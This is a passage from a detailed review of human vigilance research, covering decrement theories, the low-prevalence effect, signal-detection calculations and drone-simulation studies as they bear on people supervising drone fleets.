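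The theory explains why decrements tend to be larger when tasks are harder or load memory. Fraulini and colleagues also describe physiological support for it. Blood flow in the brain speeds up when a vigilance task begins, then slows during the watch. It slows more when people must compare what they see with a remembered standard than when the task shows everything at once. Lost sleep makes the decrement worse, as one would expect if people then start with a smaller supply of mental resources.

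Reduced blood flow is not decisive evidence of depletion, because blood flow might also fall when people stop trying. The psychometric curves also fit the depletion theory poorly. If depletion weakens discrimination, sensitivity should have fallen in experiments designed to be exhausting, but it did not. *Deconstructing the Vigilance Decrement* counts its results as a challenge to the theory for this reason.

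Incentives pose another problem for the idea that performance declines because mental resources run out, since the prospect of losing more money should not restore them. Esterman, Grosso and colleagues (2016) had people do a sustained-attention task under two payment schemes. In one, each error cost a little money, and performance declined as usual. In the other, people stood to lose all $18 if they responded wrongly to a single target that always came near the end. Performance declined less under this scheme, especially among people who did it second and so had some experience of the task.

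A defender of resource theory can answer that people hold back a reserve and use it only when the stakes are high enough. Hemmerich and colleagues describe a physical version of this idea in which brain cells called astrocytes store glycogen that neurons can draw on in short bursts. They consider the evidence insufficient so far. Unless someone can measure the reserve independently of performance, this reply makes the theory compatible with almost any result. Drone simulations with frequent events have since tested the theory on displays more like those a supervisor uses.

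### Mindlessness and underload

Ian Robertson, Tom Manly and their colleagues proposed nearly the opposite in the late 1990s. They argued that repetitive work with long gaps between signals demands too little, so people settle into a routine and withdraw their attention without meaning to. If underload is the cause, people should miss more signals in a quieter task.

The Sustained Attention to Response Task, used to study lapses of attention, reverses the usual vigilance task. People press a key for every digit except one, and must hold back when that rare digit appears. The constant pressing is supposed to make the routine automatic. People who describe themselves as absent-minded in daily life made more errors on the task. Other researchers have found that people report more off-task thoughts as a task goes on, and that more varied or engaging tasks can improve performance.

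But in a 1994 study by Grubb and colleagues, absent-minded people did as well as others on a conventional vigilance task, though they rated it as more mentally demanding. The reversed task may also measure something else. Bedi and colleagues concluded in 2024 that errors on it are associated with an overly lenient criterion, and that its digits are too easy to tell apart for it to be a good test of vigilance.

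Grier, Warm and colleagues (2003), in *The Vigilance Decrement Reflects Limitations in Effortful Attention, Not Mindlessness*, tested the two theories against each other. They asked 64 students to inspect images of electronic parts for 50 minutes. Twenty images appeared each minute, each for a fifth of a second. Each image showed a large dot between two small ones, and in one in 20 a small dot was too far from the center, which meant the part was damaged. Half the students pressed a key for damaged parts, and the other half pressed it only for good parts, as in Robertson's task.

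If the reversed task makes people mindless, those who do it should find it less effortful and think about it less. Half of each group rated the task's workload afterward on NASA's Task Load Index, a standard questionnaire, and the other half reported their stress before and after. Workload ratings were high and almost identical in the two groups, and far above those that other students gave a simple card-sorting task. Both groups were distressed by the end, and their worries about their performance had increased by about the same amount. Detection declined in both, though more steeply in the conventional task. Grier and colleagues concluded that people fail at vigilance tasks despite trying hard.

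The result rules out the idea that watching is restful, but it is weaker evidence against lapses of attention. Someone who repeatedly loses focus and has to regain it might well rate the task as exhausting, and a single rating at the end cannot distinguish that from 50 minutes of steady effort. Both groups also finished with unusually low task engagement scores, which an underload theorist would expect.

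The reversed task is also hard to interpret because not pressing counted as reporting damage, so a student who stopped responding would have been scored as catching every damaged part. Failures to respond may partly explain why the reversed-task group raised false alarms on 15.8% of good parts, compared with 3.0% in the conventional group. Grier and colleagues preferred another explanation, a conflict between the habit of pressing and the need to hold back. False alarms did not rise significantly during the watch, so growing inattention was probably not the main reason.

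Some researchers treat overload and underload as two ends of one scale. One study found steep decrements at low and high mental load and none in between. Hemmerich and colleagues note, however, that this pattern does not always replicate.

### Resource control and mind-wandering

Thomson, Besner and Smilek proposed a compromise in 2015. They assumed that the supply of attention stays constant and that the mind wanders by default, so staying on a task takes continuous executive control, the deliberate direction of one's own thoughts. As the watch goes on, this control weakens and attention drifts from the task to personal concerns.

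This explains how a watch can be both dull and tiring, since holding off other thoughts takes effort. It also fits Esterman's result, because a large enough stake gives people a reason to reassert control. There is little direct evidence. One study found a small correlation between the decline in vigilance and a decline in executive control, while another found no decline in executive control.

The theory's main gap is that it does not explain why control should weaken if no resource runs out. Thomson and colleagues suggested that people adopt less effortful strategies once they learn how rare signals are. According to the opportunity-cost model, a more general account of mental effort, people also continually weigh the task against other uses of their attention, usually without noticing. A supervisor who has watched normal flights for an hour has learned that the next minute will probably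 contain no anomaly. Paying less attention would be reasonable if missing an anomaly did not have such serious consequences.

The theory also shares a weakness with depletion. Gyles and colleagues point out that if attention declines gradually, whatever the reason, sensitivity should decline too, and in most of the recent curves it doesn't. Those curves fit better with attention that switches fully on and off.

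### Expectancy and probability matching

James Deese proposed in 1955 that observers keep a running average of how often signals have appeared and use it to predict the next one. Craig developed the idea in the 1970s. He argued that observers tend to match their number of reports to the number of signals they think there are, which is called probability matching. They usually overestimate at first and report too much, then cut back as they learn, so both hits and false alarms fall. Craig analyzed 30 published studies and found strong support for this pattern.

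The theory predicts an alarming drop in detection when applied to a fleet. With six anomalies in 1,200 looks, a supervisor with 90% hits and 5% false alarms makes about 65 reports. To match the number of anomalies, the supervisor would have to cut that to about six. If d′ stays at 2.93, c has to rise to about 1.37, and the supervisor then catches only 54% of the anomalies, with almost as many false reports as correct ones. The supervisor misses more because they have learned that a doubtful sign is nearly always innocent, not because anything is wrong with their eyesight or concentration.

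Expectancy is the best available explanation for the stricter criterion, the change that researchers find most consistently, but several older findings don't fit it. A half-hour break restored the performance of Mackworth's participants, who presumably did not forget during the break how rare the signals were. His instruction to expect more signals didn't help, although experience may matter more than instructions. The wartime radar operators' detection still declined, even though they should have had little left to learn. Craig himself regarded matching as a byproduct of poor training, and the theory doesn't explain lapses of attention.

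### What the theories predict for a quiet fleet

All four explanations are vague enough to fit results that seem to contradict them, and some researchers have tried to make them more exact. *A Computational Cognitive Model of the Vigilance Decrement* (2025) starts from the criticism that resource depletion is "at best a qualitative and vague model". A computational model requires precise assumptions. A depletion model, for instance, must specify how much of the resource each event uses, how fast people recover, and how a smaller supply changes s, k or L in the equation above. Two theories that both predict a decline in performance may then predict different curves.

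The theories are compatible. A supervisor might need stronger evidence before reporting an anomaly because anomalies are rare, and also have more lapses of attention because the work is dull. The psychometric studies suggest that this combination is common. Depletion remains most plausible for fast displays that place heavy demands on memory, and a well-designed fleet display can avoid both features. With slow displays and reliable aircraft, expectancy and disengagement look like the larger risks.

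| Theory | Prediction for a supervisor of quiet aircraft | Remedy it favors |
|---|---|---|
| Resource depletion | Detection falls fastest when there are many readings to compare from memory, and a clear, slow display slows the fall | Rest breaks, more conspicuous signals, fewer items to inspect |
| Mindlessness and underload | The quieter the watch, the more often the supervisor stops attending, and even obvious faults go unreported | More varied work, a useful second task, more active involvement |
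| Resource control | Thoughts drift as the watch goes on but return quickly when something important seems likely | Prompts, higher perceived stakes, a more engaging task |
| Expectancy | The supervisor keeps looking but dismisses doubtful signs, and may be strict from the first minute after weeks without a fault | Artificial signals, feedback, training with realistic fault rates |

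## How the rarity of anomalies and the size of the fleet affect detection

People miss a larger share of signals when signals are rare, which researchers call the low-prevalence effect. It differs from a vigilance decrement, in which detection gets worse during a watch. A supervisor who catches 90% of anomalies at the start of a watch and 75% at the end shows a vigilance decrement, and a break might restore that person's performance. A break would probably do little for a supervisor who catches 60% throughout because anomalies are too rare to expect.

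### Signal probability during a watch

Baddeley and Colquhoun (1969), in *Signal Probability and Vigilance*, measured both effects in one 40-minute task. According to *The vigilance decrement*, a row of six disks appeared every two seconds, and participants had to report any row in which one disk was slightly larger than the rest. Signals made up 2%, 6%, 18%, 24% or 36% of the rows, with a separate group for each level. Over 1,200 rows, the first group saw about 24 signals and the last about 432.

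The groups with more frequent signals had more hits and more false alarms, so signal probability seemed to change people's criterion for reporting a signal but not their sensitivity (d′). Over the 40-minute watch, hits and false alarms both tended to fall, while d′ stayed level on average. The criterion became a little stricter, especially in the groups with rare signals, but this change was much smaller than the differences between groups. If the same is true of fleets, a supervisor's detection rate at the start of a watch may be a bigger problem than the decline that follows.

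Making signals more common doesn't seem to prevent the decline, at least within a modest range. Skinner, Ruacho and colleagues (2025), in *Target Probability, Response Demands, and the Vigilance Decrement*, had 56 people watch a stream of images and respond to any that lasted 1.2 seconds instead of the usual 0.8. Every participant did the task at target rates of 10%, 15% and 20%. People responded more often when targets were more common, but detection still declined with time on task.

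However, unlike in Baddeley and Colquhoun's experiment, sensitivity fell during the task and was higher when targets were more common. As in earlier studies, lapses of attention could explain the fall. Even the rarest targets in this experiment appeared in one image in ten, far more often than anomalies would occur in a reliable fleet.

### Rare targets in visual search

Interest in rarity revived in 2005 because of airport security. In a typical visual-search experiment, people look at a still picture, press one key if it contains a target and another if it doesn't, and then see the next picture. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that signals in the older vigilance work were brief, whereas a baggage screener or radiologist can look at an image for as long as they like. One might therefore hope that rarity would do less harm.

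Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner found that people missed far more targets when targets were rare. Participants searched pictures somewhat like those that baggage screeners see, and missed 7% of targets when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. The researchers proposed that after a long run of pictures without targets, people give up each search sooner, often before they reach the target.

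Fleck and Mitroff offered a less worrying explanation in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007). They suspected that people often saw the target but had already pressed the "absent" key out of habit. Twenty young adults looked for a tool among 3 to 18 everyday objects, and half of the participants had an extra key for reversing their previous answer.

| Share of pictures with a tool | Missed, no correction key | Missed, with the key, before corrections | Missed, with the key, after corrections |
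|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 8% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 27% | 10% |

People used the key almost entirely to correct misses. When their corrections were counted, rarity had no statistically significant effect. The group without the key also slowed down just after missing a rare tool, as people do when they realize they have made a mistake, although nobody had told them they were wrong. But the experiment was small. The drop from 27% to 10% is based on ten people who each saw only about 20 tools in the rare condition, or about 200 in total.

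If Fleck and Mitroff are right that people often miss rare targets because they have got into the habit of pressing the "no target" key, rarity should cause fewer misses among fleet supervisors, who don't press a key to report that a drone is normal.

### Replies to the hasty-response explanation

Wolfe's group tried slowing people down by giving them "speeding tickets" for fast answers. Miss rates stayed fairly high, which suggests that haste was not the whole problem. Fleck and Mitroff replied that people may have waited before starting to search, or that keeping track of their own speed may have distracted them.

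Other attempts to make people search more thoroughly also failed. Kunar, Rich and Wolfe (2010), in *Spatial and temporal separation fails to counteract the effects of low prevalence*, split each display in two. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, list several more failed attempts, including one that used an eye tracker to show people which parts of the picture they hadn't looked at yet.

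Eye tracking also provides more direct evidence that most misses don't come from pressing the wrong key in haste. In an experiment by Peltier and Becker in which 10% of trials contained a target, people had never looked directly at the target in 76% of misses. Someone might notice a target from the corner of their eye and still press the wrong key, but this is unlikely to explain most of those cases.

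The studies most relevant to fleets use displays that people watch continuously, with no key for reporting that a target is absent. In *Target-rate effect in continuous visual search* (Chan and Chan, 2022), students watched 35 disks that kept changing color. Occasionally one turned green for two seconds, and the student had to press the space bar. This happened 60 times in one 15-minute session and 10 times in the other. Students missed a larger share of the targets in the session with 10, and were slower to respond to the ones they caught.

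In a second experiment, students watched for both green bars and vertical bars. Each session had 70 targets, 60 of one kind and 10 of the other. Students missed each kind more often when it was the rarer one. A general loss of alertness can't explain this, because both kinds appeared in the same session. This suggests that a fleet supervisor who deals with gusts every day may still not be ready for a fault that appears once a year.

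Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2024), in *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect*, used a display that looks more like a traffic map. For 24 minutes, 24 letter-like shapes drifted across the screen, each taking about six seconds to cross. A target appeared in 40% of the six-second periods for some people and in 10% for others. The 40% group caught about 43% of targets and the 10% group about 37%. The gap was small but similar to the one in a version with still pictures, where people could stop searching early.

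People watching the moving version caught most of their targets near the middle of the screen. They may have kept their eyes there and waited for shapes to drift past. A fleet supervisor who did the same would be slow to notice a drone in trouble at the edge of the map.

Hasty key presses probably explain part of the effect in fast picture tasks, but rarity also causes misses without them. *The ultra-rare-item effect*, a later paper by Mitroff and Biggs, supports this with data from millions of searches in a game in which players looked for illegal items. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found 92% of items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of the 30 items that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Some of the rare items may have been harder to recognize, so rarity may not account for the whole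 gap.

### A stricter criterion or a wandering mind

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026), the largest analysis to date, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. It attributes the effect to a change in criterion, the amount of evidence people need before they report a target. The criterion was about 1.8 standard deviations stricter when targets were rare, while sensitivity showed no reliable change. The true shift may be smaller, since small studies tended to report the most extreme results and more than half of the eligible comparisons lacked usable data.

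The finding of no change in sensitivity also deserves some caution, because false alarms are so scarce in these tasks. Fleck and Mitroff's design had 100 tool-free pictures in the frequent condition and 980 in the rare one. If someone raises no false alarms in either, the usual correction, which counts half a false alarm, gives rates of 0.5% and 0.05%. With the same hit rate in both conditions, this difference alone makes c about 0.35 higher and d′ about 0.7 higher in the rare condition. Where analysts had to apply the correction, it could exaggerate the shift to a stricter criterion and hide a real loss of sensitivity.

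Caruso and colleagues also found that people became even stricter about reporting a target when they learned after every picture whether they had been right. When targets are rare, nearly all of that feedback confirms that there was nothing to find. Supervisors get similar feedback whenever a drone they didn't worry about lands safely. But that feedback comes minutes later, and the analysis found no reliable effect for summary feedback, although that result came from a single publication.

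Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, proposed mind wandering as a different cause. Sixty people searched for a T among Ls in 1,420 displays, with a target in either 10% or 50% of them. A quarter of the displays were followed by a question about whether the person had been thinking about the search or something else. People missed more targets when their minds had wandered. In most of the statistical comparisons, knowing how common the targets were did not help predict misses once mind wandering was taken into account.

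Dewis and colleagues were surprised by this, but did not conclude that mind-wandering explains everything, because the best models were only slightly better than the others. Their response-time data are also evidence against that explanation, since people answered "absent" faster when targets were rare but slower when their minds had wandered. It's also hard to see how mind-wandering could make students miss mainly the rarer of two targets in the same session, as they did in Chan and Chan's experiment. In that study's last experiment, students also had to detect flashes as a separate test of vigilance, and they did equally well on this test whether targets were frequent or rare. Mind-wandering is probably only one cause of the low-prevalence effect.

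### An invented fleet

The following invented figures illustrate how rare anomalies could be. Suppose that one anomaly occurs per 1,000 aircraft-hours, that anomalies are independent, and that every aircraft flies continuously through an eight-hour shift. The supervisor tries to look at each aircraft once a minute.

| | 10 aircraft | 50 aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft-hours per shift | 80 | 400 |
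| Anomalies per shift | 0.08 | 0.4 |
| Average gap between anomalies | 12.5 shifts | 2.5 shifts |
| Shifts with no anomaly at all | 92% | 67% |
| Looks per shift | 4,800 | 24,000 |
| Looks per anomaly | 60,000 | 60,000 |

With 50 aircraft, the supervisor meets five times as many anomalies, which should make them easier to remember and expect. But there are also five times as many normal readings, so the share of looks that reveal an anomaly stays at one in 60,000, or 0.0017%. (An anomaly that stays visible for several minutes gives the supervisor several chances to see it, which raises the share for both fleets equally.)

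The supervisor of 50 aircraft should be readier for an anomaly if people's expectations depend on the number of anomalies per week, but the larger fleet offers no advantage if they depend on the share of looks that find one. The experiments on signal probability can't settle this, because Baddeley and Colquhoun kept the number of rows fixed, so signals per hour and signal probability rose together. The event-rate experiments that raised signals and events in proportion are a closer match to adding aircraft, and performance got worse in them. But their participants never went more than a few minutes without a signal, so they had no time to forget what one looked like.

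A supervisor may also be unable to check fifty aircraft a minute. One who can check only ten a minute would take five minutes to get around the whole fleet, and would have only a 40% chance of catching an anomaly that stays visible for two minutes. Even with perfect attention, this supervisor would miss 0.24 anomalies per shift and catch 0.16, which is still more practice than a supervisor of ten aircraft would get from catching all 0.08.

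### Adding an automatic alert

Now suppose that software catches 99% of anomalies and raises one false alert per 100 aircraft-hours. In 1,000 aircraft-hours there will be, on average, 0.99 real alerts and 10 false ones, so the share of alerts that are real is

0.99 / (0.99 + 10) ≈ 9%.

This share is the same for any fleet size, but the supervisor of 10 aircraft gets about 0.9 alerts per shift and the supervisor of 50 gets about 4.4.

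The supervisor now mainly judges a few alerts instead of searching thousands of normal readings, and about one alert in eleven is real. That is within the range that Baddeley and Colquhoun tested. It also calls for a much more lenient criterion. In signal detection theory, the best criterion is

c = ln[(1 − p) / (p × V)] / d′

where p is the signal probability and V is how many times worse a miss is than a false alarm. The table uses the d′ of 2.93 from the earlier examples, and assumes that the supervisor can tell real alerts from false ones as well as faulty drones from normal ones.

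| What the supervisor judges | Best c and hit rate if a miss is no worse than a false alarm | Best c and hit rate if a miss is 100 times worse |
|---|---|---|
| A single look, with no alert (p = 1 in 60,000) | 3.76, 1% | 2.19, 23% |
| An alert (p = 9%) | 0.79, 75% | −0.78, 99% |

A supervisor without alerts who tried to make as few errors as possible would report almost nothing. If the supervisor has alerts and a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the best policy is to act on nearly every real alert, even though this means also acting on about a quarter of the false ones.

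Supervisors may not behave this way. They learn from experience, and a new supervisor has a 39% chance of seeing only false alerts in the first ten. With 10 aircraft, those ten alerts would take about 11 shifts to occur. A supervisor who matched the number of interventions to the number of real faults would dismiss most alerts. If this supervisor's criterion were 0.79 and they acted on 75% of real alerts, they would respond to about 74% of anomalies, even though the software detects 99%.

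People may also respond more slowly to alerts they trust less. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* compared two experiments on spotting road hazards. People responded to valid warnings in 0.28 seconds on average when every scene contained a hazard and 1.67 seconds when only half did. The experiments may have differed in other ways, so rarity may not be the only reason for the gap.

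Detecting the 1% of anomalies that the software misses is still a vigilance task, and a nearly hopeless one. These anomalies occur once per 100,000 aircraft-hours. A supervisor of 10 aircraft would see one every 1,250 shifts, or more than five years at 220 shifts a year, and a supervisor of 50 would see one every 250 shifts. Better software makes them rarer, which gives the supervisor even less reason to expect them.

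### How long it takes to prove that supervisors catch anomalies

An operator might want to show that its supervisors miss fewer than 5% of anomalies. If the true miss rate were exactly 5%, the chance of catching n anomalies in a row would be 0.95ⁿ. This drops below 5% at n = 59, so catching 59 anomalies without a miss is enough to show, with 95% confidence, that the miss rate is below 5%.

In the invented fleet without alerts, a supervisor would need about 750 shifts to encounter 60 anomalies when monitoring 10 aircraft, and about 150 shifts when monitoring 50. At 220 shifts a year, that is about three and a half years for 10 aircraft and eight months for 50. A single miss raises the number of anomalies needed from 59 to 93. Even good supervisors will often fail the test, since someone who misses 2% of anomalies has only a 30% chance of catching 59 in a row.

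An operator can get an answer sooner by pooling data from its supervisors. Twenty-five people, each watching 10 aircraft, would need only 30 shifts apiece, but the result would be an average that could hide one person who misses far more anomalies than the rest. Someone would also have to check the flight logs for anomalies the supervisors missed.

Measuring a vigilance decrement takes much longer. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the hit rate from 85% early in the watch to 75% late in it, at the usual 5% significance level, an operator would need about 250 anomalies in each part of the watch. That would take 6,250 shifts with 10 aircraft per supervisor, or 1,250 with 50. The operator would need about 75,000 shifts with 10 aircraft per supervisor to show that supervisors catch 95% of the anomalies that the alert software misses.

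## Simulated drone surveillance with frequent events

Researchers can measure a vigilance decrement in an afternoon with a simulator, because they can make events as common as they like. Measuring one in people who supervise a reliable fleet would take thousands of shifts, because events are rare. However, participants in the simulations are much busier than a fleet supervisor would be.

Drone simulations also bear on an older dispute about what causes the decrement. Peter Hancock argued in 2013 that laboratory displays largely create it, because they bore people and give them no control over what they do. Joel Warm's group expected a decrement wherever automation turns an operator into a monitor, however good the display. A simulation with several kinds of task is less dull than watching a clock face, and switching between tasks may let people recover some attention for one while they work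 on another.

### Four simulated aircraft for two hours

Ryan Wohleber, Gerald Matthews and colleagues tested this in an experiment published in 2019. After about an hour of training, 131 psychology students at the University of Central Florida each spent two hours in charge of four simulated military aircraft. Software chose the routes, and the students handled seven other kinds of task, with about two tasks arriving per minute in total.

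The two most important tasks involved images that the aircraft collected as they passed their targets. Each image waited in a queue until the student opened it or it timed out. In the easier task, students had 30 seconds to count the green diamonds among 19 to 26 symbols on a map. They chose from eight answers, one of which the software had highlighted. In the harder task, they had 20 seconds to study a photograph of two to seven tanks. Enemy tanks differed only slightly from friendly ones, in their proportions and the length of the gun barrel. The software drew red boxes around the tanks it classed as hostile and recommended whether to authorize a strike. The student then confirmed or overruled the recommendation. Each task had 60 images over the two hours.

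The software's advice was correct 60% of the time for 64 of the students and 86.7% of the time for the other 67. The researchers chose one level below 70% and one above it because an earlier review of 20 studies had concluded that automation less than 70% reliable is worse than no automation.

The table shows how accuracy in each 15-minute block differed from accuracy in the first, measured in d, the average change in standard deviations. By convention, a d of 0.8 is large. This d is different from the sensitivity measure d′. Every drop of 0.39 or more was statistically significant.

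| Minutes | Harder task, 60% advice | Harder task, 86.7% advice | Easier task, 60% advice | Easier task, 86.7% advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15–30 | −0.29 | −0.79 | −0.95 | −0.49 |
| 30–45 | 0.05 | −0.01 | −0.28 | 0.37 |
| 45–60 | −0.62 | −0.09 | −1.05 | −0.81 |
| 60–75 | −0.53 | −0.47 | −0.40 | −0.07 |
| 75–90 | −1.04 | −1.02 | −0.10 | 0.20 |
| 90–105 | −1.99 | −0.37 | −0.39 | 0.18 |
| 105–120 | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.28 |

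On the harder task with poor advice, accuracy stayed near its starting level for about 45 minutes, then fell below it for an hour. By the seventh block, the average drop was about two standard deviations. Accuracy recovered completely in the last 15 minutes. With good advice, the drop on the same task was smaller and shorter. On the easier task, students with good advice were back at their starting level throughout the second hour, and those with poor advice were only slightly below it.

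So a decrement appeared even in a fairly varied job, which counts against the idea that it is only a product of dull laboratory displays. The shape of the decline is less certain. On the easier task, both groups did much worse in minutes 15 to 30, recovered, and did worse again in minutes 45 to 60. Tiredness doesn't come and go like that, so some blocks probably contained harder images or worse advice than others. Each block had only seven to nine images of each kind, and the researchers acknowledge that the accuracy of the advice varied somewhat between blocks. If everyone saw the same images in the same order, a single image that every student got wrong would lower a block's average by about 12 percentage points.

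The same problem could affect the harder task. Both groups dropped by about one standard deviation in minutes 75 to 90, which might mean that those photographs were difficult. Difficult photographs are a weaker explanation for the next block, since only the group with poor advice did very badly, but that group may have received a run of wrong recommendations. An experimenter could rule this out by giving different students the images in different orders.

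### The late start and the recovery at the end

Teichner found that nearly all the decline in laboratory tasks comes within the first 35 minutes. In the drone simulation, the harder task showed no lasting decline until later.

Wohleber's team suggested that the work used up attention slowly because it was fairly easy. On NASA's Task Load Index, students rated the workload at 40 out of 100 with poor advice and 32 with good advice, both below the midpoint. Under resource theory, attention might then take an hour to run low. It would run low sooner with poor advice, because students had to check it more carefully, and performance would decline first on the harder task. The results fit these predictions fairly well.

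The low ratings are also hard to reconcile with the theory that high and prolonged workload causes the decrement. People normally finish a vigilance task distressed, as Grier's participants did. The students' distress didn't rise, but their engagement with the task fell by 1.3 standard deviations. The researchers compared this to passive fatigue, the tired and detached state that people can reach in a self-driving car. Lin (2017), in *The Impact of Automation and Stress on Human Performance in UAV Operation*, found that students became more distressed and rated the workload higher when the simulation's additional tasks came more often.

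Students also left more images unopened after the first 45 minutes, on both tasks and regardless of the quality of the advice. Leaving an image unopened is closer to a lapse of attention or a lack of effort than to a loss of perception. The accuracy scores can't separate these causes, because the researchers reported the percentage of correct decisions but not hits and false alarms.

The recovery in the last block also suggests that motivation mattered. Psychologists have known since the 1960s that performance can improve when people sense that a session is nearly over, which they call an end effect. The students could see on the map how close each aircraft was to the end of its route. If seeing this was enough to restore their accuracy, they can't have lost the ability to tell the tanks apart. The researchers argued that extra motivation made up for depleted resources. Defenders of resource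 theory explain Esterman's finding that an $18 stake reduces the decline in much the same way, and the explanation is just as hard to test here. An easy set of images could also have produced some of the recovery, since accuracy was at or above its starting level in all four columns of the last row.

If the end effect is real, an employer who tests supervisors shortly before they hand over to the next shift may see them at their best and learn little about how they were doing half an hour earlier.

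### Why students relied less on the software

On the harder task, students accepted fewer of the software's recommendations as time went on, and acceptance fell faster when the advice was poor. Given the software's accuracy, they agreed with it too often at the start and too rarely by the end. The researchers had expected tired students to save effort by accepting more recommendations. On the easier task, acceptance showed no clear trend.

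Wohleber's team proposed that students treated checking the software as one more task and dropped it as they tired. This would be a poor way to save effort, since the advice was right 86.7% of the time and simply accepting it would have given a good score.

One of two simpler possible explanations is that agreement falls automatically when people's own judgment gets worse. Suppose a student ignores the advice and judges 90% of the photographs correctly. If the advice is 86.7% accurate, the student will agree with the software 79% of the time (0.867 × 0.9 + 0.133 × 0.1). If the student's accuracy drops to 75%, agreement drops to 68%, although the student was ignoring the advice all along. If the advice is 60% accurate, the same loss of accuracy lowers agreement only from 58% to 55%. Worse judgment should therefore have reduced agreement mainly among students with the more accurate advice,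 but agreement fell more among those with the less accurate advice.

Students with poor advice may instead have gradually learned how poor it was. That would explain why their agreement fell more, although they had already practiced with the same quality of advice during training. It wouldn't explain why students with good advice ended up trusting it too little. Both explanations may be partly right, but they are hard to separate because the software's accuracy changed from block to block.

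The results were of little use for choosing good monitors. Personality scores predicted performance no better than chance. Students who ended the session more distressed tended to do worse on the tank photographs if the advice they received was poor, but somewhat better if it was good. Since they reported their distress afterward, doing badly may have caused it. Each block also had only about eight photographs, too few to show which individuals declined. Hemmerich and colleagues note more generally that a decrement can be clear in a group's average but hard to see in one person.

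### Soldiers at two event rates

Kelley, Hayes and colleagues (2020), in *Sustaining Performance and Vigilance During Extended UAS Operations*, varied how often events occurred. Their participants were 22 US Army soldiers, not necessarily drone operators. Each sat at an Army drone simulator with a tablet showing a map of friendly and enemy symbols, and pressed one key when a symbol changed and another when an enemy appeared. They did this for two hours at 4 events a minute and two hours at 19 events a minute, with a 15-minute break between. Half did the slow version first. All came back for a second day.

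On the first day, the soldiers' accuracy at the slow rate averaged about 92% in the first 15 minutes, 88% in the next 15, and roughly 80% for the remaining hour and a half. At the fast rate, accuracy averaged 91% over the two hours and did not decline significantly.

The statistics are too weak to show that a slow watch causes a decrement and a busy one prevents it. Kelley and colleagues found no significant effect on accuracy when they analyzed both rates together. They then analyzed each rate separately, because the COVID-19 pandemic had cut recruitment short and left them with too few soldiers for the combined analysis to be sensitive. The decline at the slow rate only just reached the usual threshold for significance, with a p-value of 0.05. And a decline that is significant at one rate but not at the other doesn't show that the two rates differ, since the results could fall just on either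 side of that threshold.

The second day's results weaken the conclusion further. This time, accuracy at the fast rate declined significantly, and was higher in the first 15 minutes than between minutes 30 and 105. At the slow rate, the pattern over time seemed to depend on which group a soldier was in, but no individual comparison remained significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests. Half of the 20 soldiers with usable data tried a secondary task or a bright light that day, so the two days aren't strictly comparable.

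The response times are also hard to interpret. Averaged over both rates, they lengthened from 1,035 milliseconds in the first 15 minutes to 1,283 by the third block. The extra quarter of a second would make no difference in most drone emergencies, but it suggests that the soldiers were becoming less ready to respond. Kelley and colleagues write that responses were slower at the slow event rate, but the averages they give show the opposite, with 1,051 milliseconds for the slow rate and 1,449 for the fast one. They also print the same test result for the effects of time and event rate, with seven degrees of freedom for both. A comparison of eight time blocks has seven degrees of freedom, but a comparison of two rates has only one. At least one of the figures must be a mistake, so it isn't safe to cite the study on which rate made people slower.

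The first day's pattern, if real, runs against the older laboratory finding that people do worse when events come faster, but the two results may be compatible. Extra events in a laboratory task are mostly non-signals, which the observer must inspect but not report. In the Army task, the faster rate probably also brought more symbols that required a key press, which would have kept the soldiers in practice.

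The Army study also casts doubt on the low-workload explanation for the late decline in the student experiment. The soldiers rated the workload of the slow version at about 40 out of 100, the same as the students with poor advice. If low workload delays the decrement by using up attention slowly, the soldiers should also have lasted about 45 minutes, but their accuracy was already falling in the second 15-minute block. Ratings from different groups are only roughly comparable, but something other than workload probably made a difference. Variety may have, since the students moved between seven kinds of task while the soldiers watched one map for two kinds of event.

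Two unusual conditions in the Army study could have pushed the results in opposite directions. The soldiers had gone without caffeine for at least 16 hours, which may have left regular coffee drinkers drowsy. A sound also prompted them to rate their workload every two minutes, or 60 times in each two-hour watch, which presumably helped keep them awake. Most soldiers gave the same rating every time, so the researchers discarded these ratings.

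### Acting on a detection

Two experiments by Warm and his colleagues suggest that what people can do after detecting a threat affects how well they stay vigilant. In 2005, Daniel Gunn, Warm and others reported that detection of threat warnings declined during a simulated drone mission lasting just over 32 minutes. In a 2007 follow-up by Kelly Parsons, Warm and others, participants could use the mouse to destroy the threats they detected, and detection did not decline.

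One explanation is that people stay engaged when their detections have consequences. In most laboratory studies, observers press a key and nothing happens, but a supervisor who notices a stray drone can bring it back. If consequences protect against the decrement, laboratory results may overstate the danger in real control rooms.

But the contrast between the two experiments is not clear-cut. *Target Acquisition with UAVS* (Gunn, Nelson and colleagues, 2002), an earlier conference paper from the same team, describes a task in which participants who detected a threat then had to locate the target manually. If the 2005 experiment worked the same way, its participants also had something to do after each detection, yet their performance declined. The important difference might then be that Parsons's participants saw the threat destroyed, or some other change between the two simulations. The absence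 of a decline in a half-hour mission also wouldn't show that people could keep up their performance for two hours, because on the harder task in the student experiment a lasting decline began only after 45 minutes.

Acting on detections may prevent the decrement, but supervisors can act only when there is something to detect. In a fleet where anomalies are weeks apart, supervisors intervene too rarely to stay engaged.

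In the 2002 paper, people detected more threats and raised fewer false alarms with a sensory display than with a cognitive one, which relies on symbols such as digits. This means they were better at telling threats from non-threats (a higher d′), not just more willing to report threats. They also located the targets faster and found the workload lighter. For a fleet, this favors showing battery charge as a bar, whose length the supervisor can compare at a glance, rather than as a percentage. However, the improvement was in overall detection, and a display that is easier to read may not reduce the decline over a watch.

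### How close these tasks come to fleet supervision

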